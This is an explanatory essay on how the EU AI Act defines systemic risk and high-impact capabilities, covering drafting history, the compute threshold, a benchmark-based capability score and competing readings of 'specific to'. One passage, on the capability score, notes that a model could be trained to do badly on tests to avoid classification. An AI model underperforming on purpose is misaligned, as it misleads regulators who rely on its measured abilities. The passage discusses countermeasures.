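# The link between systemic risk and high-impact capabilities in the EU AI Act

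## The two definitions and why their wording matters

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence and entered into force on 1 August 2024. One chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which are large models that can do many different tasks and that other companies build into their products. Every provider, meaning a company that puts such a model on the EU market under its own name, must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used to train the model. Providers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, report serious incidents, protect the models against cyberattack, and assess and reduce the "systemic risks" they pose. The Act defines those risks by reference to what the most advanced models can do, but it is not obvious how closely a risk must be tied to those capabilities.

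Suppose a chatbot from a few years ago can write a convincing fraudulent email in the name of somebody's bank. A frontier model (one of the most capable models of the day) can write the same email, but it can also research the victim, answer replies and keep ten thousand such conversations going at once. Both models can cause people to lose their savings. But a systemic risk under the Act has to be "specific to" the capabilities of the most advanced models. If that phrase excludes every harm that a weaker model can also cause, the provider of the frontier model can leave fraud out of its systemic-risk work, however much better its model is at fraud. If it is enough that the frontier model makes the harm much more likely or much worse, fraud may well count.

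### What the definitions contain

The wording is on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, part of an official website that reproduces the Act article by article. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk in one long sentence, which breaks into these conditions:

- The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". This is the specificity requirement.
- It must have "a significant impact on the Union market". That impact can come from the models' "reach", roughly how widely businesses and the public use them, or from "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on society as a whole, fundamental rights, safety, public security or public health.
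- It must be a risk "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain", the chain that runs from the model's developer, through the businesses that build on the model, to the people who use the result.

The only "or" that offers a choice of grounds is inside the market-impact condition, so on its face the definition requires a risk to meet all the conditions. It excludes an enormous harm that has nothing to do with advanced capabilities, and also a harm that only frontier models can cause but that would not affect the Union market. The wording is a little loose, but the plural "their" in "due to their reach" has to refer to the models (or, less naturally, to the capabilities), not to the risk. The number of people who use a model is therefore part of the definition as a reason why a risk matters to the market. It is much harder to say whether that number can also stand in for capability.

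The specificity requirement depends on a second definition. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". This definition is purely comparative, with no list of dangerous abilities, test score or date. Applying it requires knowing which models are the most advanced, and that can change when a new model is released. The old chatbot in the fraud example may have been among them on the day of its release.

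A third definition, in Article 3(2), defines "risk" as the probability of harm combined with its severity, so a risk is not the same as a type of harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old chatbot gives a fraudster a 1% chance of taking €1,000 from a given victim, and the frontier model gives a 20% chance of taking €50,000. The Act prescribes no formula for combining probability and severity, but the simplest method, multiplying them, gives an expected loss of €10 with the old chatbot and €10,000 with the frontier model. The harm is fraud in both cases, but the risk is a thousand times larger with the frontier model. Whether *fraud* is specific to advanced capabilities is therefore a separate question from whether *this much risk of fraud* is, and the answers may differ. Article 3(2) gives some textual support for asking the second question, but it does not settle what "specific to"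 means.

### Where the definitions take effect

Comparing a model's capabilities with those of its rivals takes a lot of work, so the legislators added a shortcut based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), this number is typically proportional to the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) multiplied by the number of training examples, and providers can estimate it fairly easily. Under Article 51(2), a model that took more than 10^25 floating-point operations to train is presumed to have high-impact capabilities unless its provider shows otherwise. The threshold for this compute presumption is a hundred times the 10^23 operations that the Commission uses in its rough test for whether a model is general-purpose.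 The Commission acknowledges that compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

The two definitions then do their work at different points in the Act, and not always together.

According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model is classified in the heavier tier if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission designates it as having equivalent capabilities or impact. The tier's name, "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", is misleading because a model can enter on the capability route without anyone identifying a systemic risk. That route depends on the definition of high-impact capabilities in Article 3(64), and the specificity requirement plays no direct part in it.

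The definition of systemic risk matters when a provider exercises its right to object. Under Article 52(2), as given on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider of a model that meets the capability condition may argue that "exceptionally" the model "does not present, due to its specific characteristics, systemic risks". Judging that argument requires deciding what a systemic risk is.

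The same goes for Article 55(1)(b), which requires every provider in the heavier tier to assess and mitigate systemic risks. This is probably where the wording matters most from day to day. Article 3(64) helps determine which providers have this duty, and Article 3(65) determines which harms they have to cover. In the fraud example, everyone agrees that the frontier model belongs in the tier, but not on whether its provider has to study fraud. A narrow reading of "specific to" favours the provider under both articles, since it leaves fewer risks to assess and makes it easier to argue that a model presents none.

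### Who decides what the words mean

Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, and it does not appear to have ruled on the phrase "specific to the high-impact capabilities". Until it does, the Commission's reading matters most in practice, because the Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, through its AI Office. The Commission acknowledges in its July 2025 guidelines that they do not bind providers, but says it will base its enforcement on them. A provider can disagree with the guidelines but must be ready to defend its view before the Court.

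An introductory paragraph in the guidelines describes systemic risks as risks "specific to the most advanced general-purpose AI models", while the Act ties them to the *capabilities* of such models. A risk could be specific to these models for another reason, for instance because they have the most users, and it would then fit the guidelines' paraphrase better than the Act's definition. This difference deserves little weight, because the paragraph is background and the guidelines quote Article 3(65) in full a few pages later.

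The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, also from July 2025, is a voluntary document that providers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Its Safety and Security chapter sets out how to deal with systemic risk. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. According to one of its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs that precede a law's articles), codes of this kind have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". Following the Code therefore does not by itself mean that a provider complies with the law. The amendment also removed the Commission's power to approve such a code through a formal legal act. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result. The Code can thus show how its drafters and the Commission understand Article 3(65), but it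 cannot change what the article means.

### How the wording came about

Lawyers often look at the drafting history of an unclear text, but here that history is short and explains less than one would hope.

The Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021. The Council, representing the member states' governments, settled its position on 6 December 2022, and the European Parliament did so on 14 June 2023. The Council wanted rules for general-purpose AI *systems*, while the Parliament wanted rules for "foundation models", then a common name for large models with many uses. They had to reconcile the two approaches in trilogues, which are closed negotiations between Parliament, Council and Commission. Spain held the rotating presidency of the Council in the second half of 2023, so Spanish officials had to draft the compromises.

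The Presidency's note of 17 October 2023, one of a series titled Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), offered only "landing zones" on foundation models, "without concrete drafting proposals", so there was not yet anything to define. A special tier was already under discussion, though. An industry statement of 24 October, European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), describes a Presidency plan with three tiers, the second of them for "very capable" foundation models. Google's *non paper AIA tiered approach* (2023), from the same month, commented on this plan and asked that the Act aim at "new risks that relate to new capabilities". That request is very close to the idea behind the specificity requirement. Nothing in the Council's notes shows that the drafters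 took the idea from Google, and the company wanted voluntary codes, not the Act, to settle which models were in scope.

The label "high impact" came into use after the trilogue of 24 October, but its criteria still had to be defined, as the law firm Morgan Lewis' *European Trilogue Session on EU AI Act Concludes with Questions Remaining* (2023) reported. In early November the Presidency proposed that providers of the most powerful models assess their systemic risks, which led to a dispute over how to identify those models, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk*. On 18 November, France, Germany and Italy opposed any binding rules for foundation models. They argued in a joint paper, described in Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, that the risks lie in how people apply AI systems and not in the technology itself.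 If that were right, tying a legal definition of risk to a model's capabilities would make little sense.

The Council of the European Union's note of 28 November 2023 tied systemic risk to high-impact capabilities and contains both key phrases, "specific to the high-impact capabilities" and "the most advanced general purpose AI models". The phrases may be somewhat older, because the Council Presidency had been consulting the governments on compromise proposals since 9 November. The note's definition of high-impact capabilities was almost final, but its definition of systemic risk changed before the Act was adopted.

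| Element | Presidency text, 28 November 2023 | Adopted Act |
|---|---|---|
| High-impact capabilities | Match or exceed those of the most advanced models | Same |
| Source of a systemic risk | "specific to the high-impact capabilities" | Same |
| Effect the risk must have | Potential for serious harm to products, capital, services and society, including national security, public policy and public health | Significant impact on the Union market, through reach or through negative effects on people and society |
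| Spread along the value chain | Not mentioned | Required |
| Wide use of a model | Separate ground for classification, presumed at 10,000 registered business users in the EU | Part of the definition of systemic risk, and a factor in designation |
| Compute presumption | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^25 operations |

As the row on wide use shows, the November text let a model enter the heavier tier because it had "a significant impact on the internal market due to its reach", even if it lacked advanced capabilities. Its provider would have had to assess systemic risks, which were by definition specific to capabilities the model might not have. Read strictly, the duty would have been empty for models that qualified by reach alone. By January 2024 this separate ground had gone, but nearly the same words about market impact and reach appear in the adopted Article 3(65). The drafters moved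 them from the rule on which models are in the tier to the rule on which risks count, which would explain why they fit so awkwardly in the sentence.

The November text also defined a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" as one with high-impact capabilities whose outputs "may not be known and understood at the moment of its development and release". This definition, which was later dropped, was the only one that gave a reason for linking systemic risk to advanced capabilities, namely that nobody can yet predict what such models will do. Article 3 now includes the link without explaining it.

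Negotiators reached a political agreement at the trilogue of 6 to 8 December. The Council's public summary, reprinted in *Council of the EU summary of AI Act agreement* (2023) on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, describes high-impact foundation models as having capabilities and performance "well above the average". That is a much lower bar than matching the most advanced models, since a model can be well above average and still far from the top. But this is a press summary, and the Presidency's draft already contained the stricter comparison. The summary also mentions that these models can spread systemic risks "along the value chain", which the definition of 28 November did not mention.

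Technical work followed in January. The Council of the European Union's note of 26 January 2024 records a compute threshold of 10^25, which is higher than Parliament had first wanted and a tenth of the figure in the Council's mandate. The note adds that the Commission will have to adjust the threshold as the technology develops, so that it keeps matching the capabilities of the most advanced models. White & Case's *The pre-final text of the EU's AI Act leaked online* (2024) reported that all 27 member states endorsed the text on 2 February. Parliament adopted its position on 13 March.

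The words "specific to" stayed the same while almost everything around them in the definition of systemic risk changed. There is little evidence that the negotiators chose them with care. The Presidency's covering note of 28 November discusses the thresholds, the obligations and the codes of practice, but does not explain "specific". The phrase may have survived because everyone agreed on what it meant, or because nobody asked during a busy fortnight.

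### The text and its enforcement in 2026

The legislators did not clarify the wording in the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026. In Article 3, the Omnibus rewrites only point 14, on safety components, and adds two definitions of company size. It amends nothing between Articles 50 and 56, so Articles 51, 52 and 55 are unchanged. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, which copies the official consolidated text of the Act and its amendments, shows Article 3(64) unaltered, and the Commission's pages for Articles 51 and 52 mark no change. The compute presumption is still at 10^25. The Omnibus was mainly about delaying and simplifying the rules for high-risk AI systems, so leaving the wording unchanged does not amount to endorsing any particular reading.

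Since 2026, misreading the definition of systemic risk can lead to a fine. The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine providers for breaching them until 2 August 2026, when its enforcement powers became available, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. For newer models, a provider that leaves fraud out of its risk assessment because weaker models can also be used to commit it now risks a fine if it has misread two words in Article 3(65).

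## What counts as a high-impact capability

Whether a risk is specific to high-impact capabilities depends on which capabilities those are. Article 3(64) defines them as capabilities that "match or exceed" those "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI ...". Almost every part of this definition is open to interpretation.

### The words of Article 3(64)

"Match or exceed" means that a new model must reach the level of the "most advanced" models. Because the definition uses the plural, and leading models are never exactly equal, a new model can qualify by matching the weakest of them, even if it falls well short of the strongest. The European Commission takes this more inclusive view in its guidelines, where it treats having high-impact capabilities as equivalent to being "amongst the 'most advanced models'". This reading fits the plural but is nearly circular, because a model has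 high-impact capabilities if it belongs to the leading group, and it belongs to that group if its capabilities are high enough. The Act does not fix the size of the group, which could be three models or thirty.

A "recorded" capability is one that somebody has measured, or at least observed and written down. An ability that nobody has tested for does not raise the bar, so the bar depends on how good the testing is, and the Act does not specify whose tests count. According to recital 111 (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu), people may understand a model's full capabilities better once it is on the market. "Recorded" applies only to the models used for comparison. For the new model, the Commission also accepts forecasts, since a provider may have to notify it of a large model before training is complete. The comparison may therefore be between a prediction about the new model and test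 results for others.

The reference set consists of "general-purpose AI models", which Article 3(63) defines to exclude models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". According to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from a professional association for privacy specialists, such models fall outside the Act altogether. If so, a prototype in a developer's laboratory cannot be part of the reference set, however capable it is. The Commission has not stated this. It is an inference from the two definitions, but it fits the word "recorded", because outsiders can hardly compare a model with results they have never seen. Excluding prototypes would also keep the bar lower. If developers kept their strongest models to themselves, the best models on the market would still count as the most advanced, and their providers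 would still have the heavier duties.

The exclusion covers only unreleased models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping. On a literal reading, it does not cover an unreleased model that a company uses for accounting or share trading. It probably does not cover a model sold in the United States but not in Europe either, since customers are not using it for prototyping. The Act's duties would not apply to that model's provider, but the model's test results could still raise the level of capability that other models must reach to count as high-impact.

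When quoting Article 3(64) in its guidelines, the Commission shortens "the most advanced general-purpose AI models" to "the most advanced models". Read literally, that would allow prototypes and specialised scientific models into the reference set. The change is almost certainly just an abbreviation, and the wording of the Act prevails in any case.

The definition is purely comparative, so "high-impact" describes how a model compares with others, not what effects it could have on the world. A model that matches the most advanced models at translating poetry is as good a candidate for the label as one that matches them at finding software flaws.

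### One overall level or several abilities

The hardest choice in interpreting "capabilities" is whether a model must match the frontier overall, in every field, or in just one. A model that leads in programming, for example, may be mediocre in biology.

The Act's wording supports reading "high-impact capabilities" as an overall level of capability. Article 51 places whole models, rather than individual abilities, in the tier with heavier obligations, and the phrase "most advanced models" also compares models as wholes. The European Commission's guidelines refer to "the level of capabilities" beyond which a model qualifies, which suggests a single scale.

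There is also a case for assessing abilities separately. The definition compares "capabilities" with "capabilities" and does not require adding them up. The purpose of the rules also supports this reading, because particular abilities cause particular harms. A model's knowledge of contract law, for example, is of little use to someone trying to make a pathogen. Annex XIII, which lists the criteria the Commission must consider before it designates a model, also suggests that the drafters did not have a single scale in mind. As reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk*, the list refers to state-of-the-art thresholds for each modality (each kind of input and output, such as text or images) and gives biological sequences as an example of a specific type.

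But the mention of specialised abilities in Annex XIII can also count against assessing abilities separately. Annex XIII governs designation, the alternative to the ordinary capability test, and the legislators may have put specialised abilities there because they took the ordinary test to be about a model's overall level. The text does not settle the matter. An overall level seems the more natural reading for deciding which models belong in the tier, and the most detailed attempt so far to turn Article 3(64) into a measurement also uses that reading.

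### The method proposed for the Joint Research Centre

From September 2024 to June 2025, the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, ran a pool of 15 outside experts on the Act's rules for general-purpose models. One of the resulting studies, *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), is about this definition. It proposes giving each model one capability score and comparing that score with a cut-off. The proposal does not represent the Commission's position, and it leaves open whether the method is suitable for the legal classification of models.

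The first step is to choose benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. A benchmark should be widely accepted, publicly available and cheap enough to run, with $1,000 and three days of one skilled person's time as rough limits. It should measure general ability or add a skill that the other tests miss. It must not be saturated, which the authors define as the three best models all scoring within one percentage point of the maximum. They suggest six:

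- MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge with ten possible answers per question
- GPQA-diamond, a set of hard questions that can take a human expert more than half an hour each
- MATH-level-5, the most difficult tier of a mathematics benchmark
- HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks
- a 50-task sample of SWE-Bench-verified, which tests models as coding agents
- a reduced version of MLE-Bench, which tests them on machine-learning engineering

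In their worked example, the authors ran only the first four, on 33 models.

The second step combines each model's four scores into one. The paper first standardises the scores by subtracting each test's average and dividing by a measure of how widely its scores are spread, so that a test with large differences does not dominate. It then applies principal component analysis, a statistical technique that finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most between models. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, so a single sum can capture much of the difference between them. The paper interprets this sum, the first component, as "general capabilities". It accounts for 69% of the variation between models in the paper's data, and the next two components account for 18% and 6%.

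Hobbhahn and colleagues justify using a statistical summary of test scores as a measure of capability by citing a 2024 paper by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto on "observational scaling laws". Ruan and colleagues found that three components explained 97% of the variation in benchmark results, and that the resulting capability measure had a log-linear relationship with compute, so each tenfold increase in compute goes with a roughly constant gain in the measure. The calculation by Hobbhahn and colleagues does not use compute, and their table has no compute figures, so a regulator could apply the method without knowing how much compute anyone had used.

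With rounded weights, the resulting formula is 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 2.30 × MATH-level-5 + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25, where each test result is a fraction between 0 and 1. The weights look unequal because the spread of scores differs from test to test. Adjusted for this, the four tests' contributions are almost equal, from 23% for HumanEval to 26% for MMLU-Pro. The authors also offer a simpler version that gives each test about a quarter of the weight, and they expect it to lose very little accuracy.

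The last step is to set the cut-off. The regulator picks a model it regards as just inside the group of most advanced models, and that model's score becomes the threshold. The paper uses OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scores 0.99, and calls the choice arbitrary. It says that by July 2025, OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic. It recommends reviewing the tests and the cut-off every six months.

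A regulator could save money by applying the tests in stages. In the paper's example, a model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro is tested no further. The next stage requires at least 40% on GPQA-diamond and 45% on MATH-level-5, and only models that pass it take the remaining, more expensive tests.

The ranking holds up fairly well when the inputs change. Kendall's tau, which equals 1 when two rankings are identical, was between 0.91 and 0.93 when any one of the four benchmarks was removed, and between 0.80 and 0.88 when two were removed. This is good evidence that the method puts models in a stable order, but not evidence of where to draw the line, which Article 3(64) leaves open. The paper leaves that to the regulator's legal, policy and risk judgement, so the method measures capability but cannot by itself determine which models are "the most advanced".

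They also describe the example as a proof of concept with known failures, one of which matters for the word "recorded". DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, scored −2.66 and came third from last, mainly because it ran out of its allowance of text before giving its answers. Taken at face value, that result would make R1 weaker than small models from years earlier. A provider could also produce a low score on purpose, by training a model to do badly on the tests or by testing it carelessly. To counter this, the authors propose a ban on training with the test questions, and a rule that the regulator's result prevails if the regulator gets much better performance with the same methods. They also expect providers to want to avoid low scores, which make a product look bad to customers.

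### What a general score misses

The table of 33 models shows how much the result depends on the choice between an overall level and separate abilities. With GPT-4o as the reference model for all three possible rules, and included in the count, the rules give very different results.

| Rule | Models that qualify, out of 33 |
|---|---|
| Match GPT-4o on all four tests | 5 |
| Match GPT-4o's overall score | 9 |
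| Match GPT-4o on at least one test | 16 |

The strict rule excludes DeepSeek-V3 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which both beat GPT-4o easily on three tests but fall slightly behind it on HumanEval. An even stricter rule, requiring a model to match the top score on every test, would leave no models in the tier, because OpenAI's o1-preview has the top score on two tests and its o3-mini has the top score on the other two.

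The loosest rule has the opposite problem, because noise in a single score can qualify a model. Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, qualifies because its mathematics score of 0.477 is just above GPT-4o's 0.476. The older Llama 2 7B qualifies with 0.733 in mathematics, although it scored 0.083 on MMLU-Pro, which is worse than guessing. That mathematics score is hard to believe, and may come from a failed run or be one of the statistical estimates used to fill in missing values. The more separate tests a model can qualify on, the more often one bad measurement decides the outcome. An overall score averages out some of these errors, which is a practical reason to prefer it.

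It also averages out real differences between models. The table applies the formula to four invented models with invented test results. The last column shows results from a virology test, also invented, that is not part of the formula.

| Invented model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH-level-5 | HumanEval | Overall score | Virology test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, strong all-rounder | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 2.68 | 0.55 |
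| B, reference model | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.24 | 0.30 |
| C, weaker all-rounder | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| D, biology specialist | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.55 | −0.28 | 0.90 |

Model B's four weighted results are 1.92, 1.64, 1.15 and 1.78, which add up to 6.49. Subtracting 5.25 leaves 1.24. If the regulator makes B the reference model, 1.24 is the cut-off. A exceeds it, B matches it by definition, and C and D fall below it.

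D has the lowest overall score of the four but is by far the best at virology. A regulator that tested in stages would miss this strength, because D scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro and drops out after the first test. Adding the virology test to the basket and taking a plain average of all five results raises D to 0.57, above C, but its three poor results keep it below B, at 0.59, and so below the cut-off.

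Hobbhahn and colleagues warn that the tests must represent the abilities of interest, and note that coding benchmarks would be no use for assessing biological capabilities. Their method measures how capable a model is in general, which may be good enough for sorting models into tiers. It is not enough for Article 3(65), because a risk can hardly be specific to an average. Judging whether the danger of a home-made pathogen is specific to high-impact capabilities requires looking at what the leading models can do in biology, and a score that mixes biology with algebra does not contain that information. The same definition may call for an overall level when the Commission classifies a model and for separate abilities when a provider works out which risks to assess. This would be untidy, but nothing in the text rules it out.

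### ESM3, a specialist outside the definition

ESM3, a family of models from the company EvolutionaryScale, is an existing example of a specialist model like D. It works with proteins instead of human language. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest, so researchers can design proteins that do not occur in nature. The smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters, is free to download. The two larger versions are available only through the company's service, which filters requests for safety.

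In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue that the duties for systemic risk should cover models like ESM3. They divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. These ratings are subjective, as they acknowledge, and no experiments support them. They also cite researchers who doubt that today's biological tools add much to the real-world risk. Even if they are right about the danger, that leaves open whether ESM3 has high-impact capabilities.

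The question of whether ESM3 has high-impact capabilities probably doesn't arise, because Article 3(64) concerns general-purpose models and ESM3 may not be one. Under the European Commission's rough test, a general-purpose model has used more than 10^23 operations in training and can generate language, or can turn text into images or video. ESM3 generates proteins. The Commission's guidelines also give models of "physical systems" as an example of what is out of scope, if they can competently perform only a narrow set of tasks. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present. Their best counter-argument comes from recital 98, which says that models with at least a billion parameters, trained by self-supervision on large amounts of data, should count as general. ESM3 meets at least the parameter threshold. In exceptional cases, the guidelines also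 count a model that fails the rough test as general-purpose, if it shows significant generality and can do a wide range of distinct tasks. It is unclear whether designing, completing and annotating proteins is a wide range of tasks or one task in several forms.

The case for the free version may be weaker on compute than the paper suggests. Qureshi and colleagues give 1.07 × 10^24 operations for the smallest ESM3, about ten times the Commission's rough threshold for a general-purpose model. But as a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (unit of data) processed, so a model with 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion training tokens would need only about 6.5 × 10^21. The published figure probably belongs to the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters. If so, the version that anyone can download meets neither part of the Commission's test.

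If the Commission accepted ESM3 as a general-purpose model anyway, its classification would depend on whether high-impact capabilities are judged by a model's overall level or by its separate abilities. ESM3 cannot read the questions in the Joint Research Centre study's tests, so there would be no basis for saying that it matches the frontier overall. If one ability is enough, it very likely qualifies, because its developers and the paper present it as state of the art in protein design.

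The paper's preferred short-term remedy avoids this choice. It proposes that the Commission treat ESM3 as general-purpose and then designate it, using the reference to biological sequences in Annex XIII. That seems legally possible, but the paper justifies it by equating high-impact capabilities with help for a would-be attacker, whereas Article 3(64) defines them by how a model's capabilities rank against those of other models, not by how dangerous they are. Designation also cannot cover a model that is too narrow to be general-purpose, since Annex XIII applies only to general-purpose models. A protein model could therefore be the best in the world at something dangerous and stay outside the systemic-risk tier. Legislators would have to amend the Act to close that gap, which the paper lists as another option.

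### A frontier model with little compute

DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is general-purpose and scored 1.83 in the table by Hobbhahn and colleagues, well above GPT-4o and slightly above Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It is unclear whether its training compute reached the threshold for the presumption. A speaker quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons said DeepSeek had shown that developers can reach frontier capabilities with less compute than that. Neither source gives a number of operations for V3, so it is an assumption that the total was below 10^25.

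On that assumption, the compute presumption does not apply. But the Act does not presume that a model below the threshold lacks high-impact capabilities, and one that matches the most advanced models still meets the definition. According to the European Commission's guidelines, such a model enters the heavier tier as soon as it meets the condition, and its provider must comply from then on.

The Commission's position is that, until it adopts further benchmarks or indicators, only compute triggers the duty to notify. (A separate compute threshold applies to companies that modify somebody else's model.) The provider of a model like V3 could therefore have the other duties that come with systemic risk without having to tell the Commission that the model exists, so nobody may notice it. The provider would have to judge for itself whether its model matches the most advanced ones, without an official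 list of those models or an official test. The Commission could settle the matter by designating the model, but it would first have to find out about it and gather the evidence.

### Why the Act relies on compute

Despite these problems, compute has the great advantage that providers can estimate it before training starts, when no benchmark results exist. It is also a single number, which is much harder to argue about than the meaning of "advanced".

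However, the number of training operations measures the computation used to train a model, not the model's capabilities. Hobbhahn and colleagues note that capability can depend heavily on the quality of the training data, which a count of operations does not capture. Better algorithms also let developers get more capability from the same number of operations, and Article 51(3) mentions such improvements as a reason to change the threshold. Some large training runs produce narrow models, such as the Commission's example of a model trained with 10^24 operations that can only transcribe speech. Capability also depends on factors partly or wholly outside the training run, such as the tools a model can use and the length of text it can handle at once. The Commission strongly advises providers to report these factors when they dispute a classification.

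If V3 used fewer than 10^25 operations, the presumption misses a capable model. The presumption also covers a model that used more operations but used them badly, even if that model is nowhere near the frontier. The model's provider can try to rebut the presumption, but only with arguments that, in the words of the European Commission, are "manifestly calling into question" it. The Commission will look at actual or predicted benchmark results, but also at how far the model exceeds 10^25 operations, even if the provider argues that compute gives a misleading picture of the model. The heavier duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the arguments.

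### The review of the threshold

The European Commission can change the threshold on its own through a delegated act, a type of secondary legislation that fills in or updates details of a law. In its questions and answers on general-purpose models, it mentions that it could change the number or add further thresholds. An added threshold could use a capability score like the one in the Joint Research Centre study.

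Pressure to update the threshold goes back at least to the summer of 2025. Luca Bertuzzi of the regulatory news service MLex reported then that the Commission planned to brief member states on an update in September (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, so the pressure did not come only from those who wanted less regulation.

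In early February 2026 the Commission drew up an internal list of priorities for secondary legislation under the Act. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that the list included the review of the compute threshold, but that the Commission had "de-prioritised" the criteria for systemic risk. It was unclear whether that meant no action during the year. These are probably the designation criteria in Annex XIII. If so, the Commission was prioritising the compute threshold, which is a proxy for capabilities, and postponing work on the criteria that deal with capabilities more directly.

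*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by 9 April the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold of 10^25 operations, although experts and governments had urged it to. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the following months. It was still in force when the Commission's enforcement powers became available in August 2026, and the Commission does not appear to have changed it since. The provider of a middling model that passes the threshold therefore has two weeks to notify the Commission, and must show that its model is not among the most advanced if it wants to leave the tier.

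## What "specific to" can mean

Even a provider that knows exactly which of its model's capabilities are high-impact still has to work out which risks are "specific to" them. In an academic comparison of the AI Act with the EU's law on online platforms, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, distinguish three ways to read the phrase:

- On the category reading, a risk is specific if less capable models do not pose that type of risk at all.
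- On the level reading, a risk is specific if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models than in less capable ones.
- On the presence reading, a risk is specific if it comes from a capability that the most advanced models have, even if weaker models have it too.

The category reading excludes fraud, because the old chatbot can already write the fake email from the bank. The level reading probably includes it, because the frontier model raises the expected loss per victim from €10 to €10,000. The presence reading also includes it, and would even if the frontier model were no better at fraud than the old chatbot.

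Hacker and colleagues sketch each reading in about a paragraph. Lawyers in a real case could say much more in support of each.

### The case for the category reading

A lawyer for a provider that wants as few duties as possible could argue from three premises:

1. Something is specific to X if it occurs with X and not without it. A disease that is specific to cattle does not affect sheep.
2. High-impact capabilities are by definition those at the level of the most advanced models, so a less capable model does not have them.
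3. A "risk" is a kind of harmful event, as in "fire risk" or "fraud risk".

A risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities if a model without them can cause the same kind of event.

The third premise has some support in the Act. Article 56, on codes of practice, deals with identifying the "type and nature" of systemic risks. Ukrow (2025) notes this when listing where the term occurs, in *Verordnung der EU über Künstliche Intelligenz (KI-VO)*, a German legal commentary on Article 3. There is also a policy argument. Because the heavier duties are expensive, it makes sense to reserve them for problems that arrived with the newest models, which is roughly what Google asked for in October 2023.

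The category reading would exclude many of the risks that people usually have in mind when they worry about advanced AI. Hacker and colleagues observe that older models already pose these types of risk, such as support for cyberattacks, disinformation campaigns and bioterrorism. Excluding them would leave the duty in Article 55 to assess and mitigate systemic risks with almost nothing to apply to, which would be odd even if, as the provider's lawyer could argue, the legislators wanted a short list.

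The category reading also depends on how finely one divides the categories. "Fraud" is an old type of risk, but "fraud by software that researches each victim and keeps ten thousand conversations going unattended" is a new one. The Act has no rule for choosing between these descriptions, so whoever chooses the description decides whether the risk counts as new. Narrow categories would give Article 55 something to apply to, but they are usually distinguished by speed, scale or success rate, which are differences of level.

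### The case for the level reading

The level reading uses the definition of risk in Article 3(2), which is the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. With that definition substituted for the word "risk", Article 3(65) refers to a combination of probability and severity that is specific to high-impact capabilities. All models might cause the same type of harm, but only the most advanced might cause it with that probability and severity. On this reading, a risk can be specific to high-impact capabilities in the same strict sense that a disease can be specific to cattle, as long as "risk" means an amount.

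Hacker and colleagues similarly argue that one may assume a risk is specific if its probability multiplied by its severity is significantly higher in more advanced models. Their example is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An older model might already give an attacker some help, but the risk still qualifies if a frontier model gives significantly more "uplift", meaning the improvement in what a person can do with the model's assistance.

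One objection to the level reading is that "specific" is not a word of degree. Legislators who wanted a test of degree could have written "significantly increased by", since they used "significant" a few words later for the impact on the market. The level reading requires adding that word to the condition about capabilities, where the Act does not have it.

The substitution is also too broad. An expected harm of 1,001 is, strictly speaking, a different amount from one of 1,000, so the slightest increase would make a risk specific to the better model. To avoid this result, readers have to add "significantly" and decide what it means.

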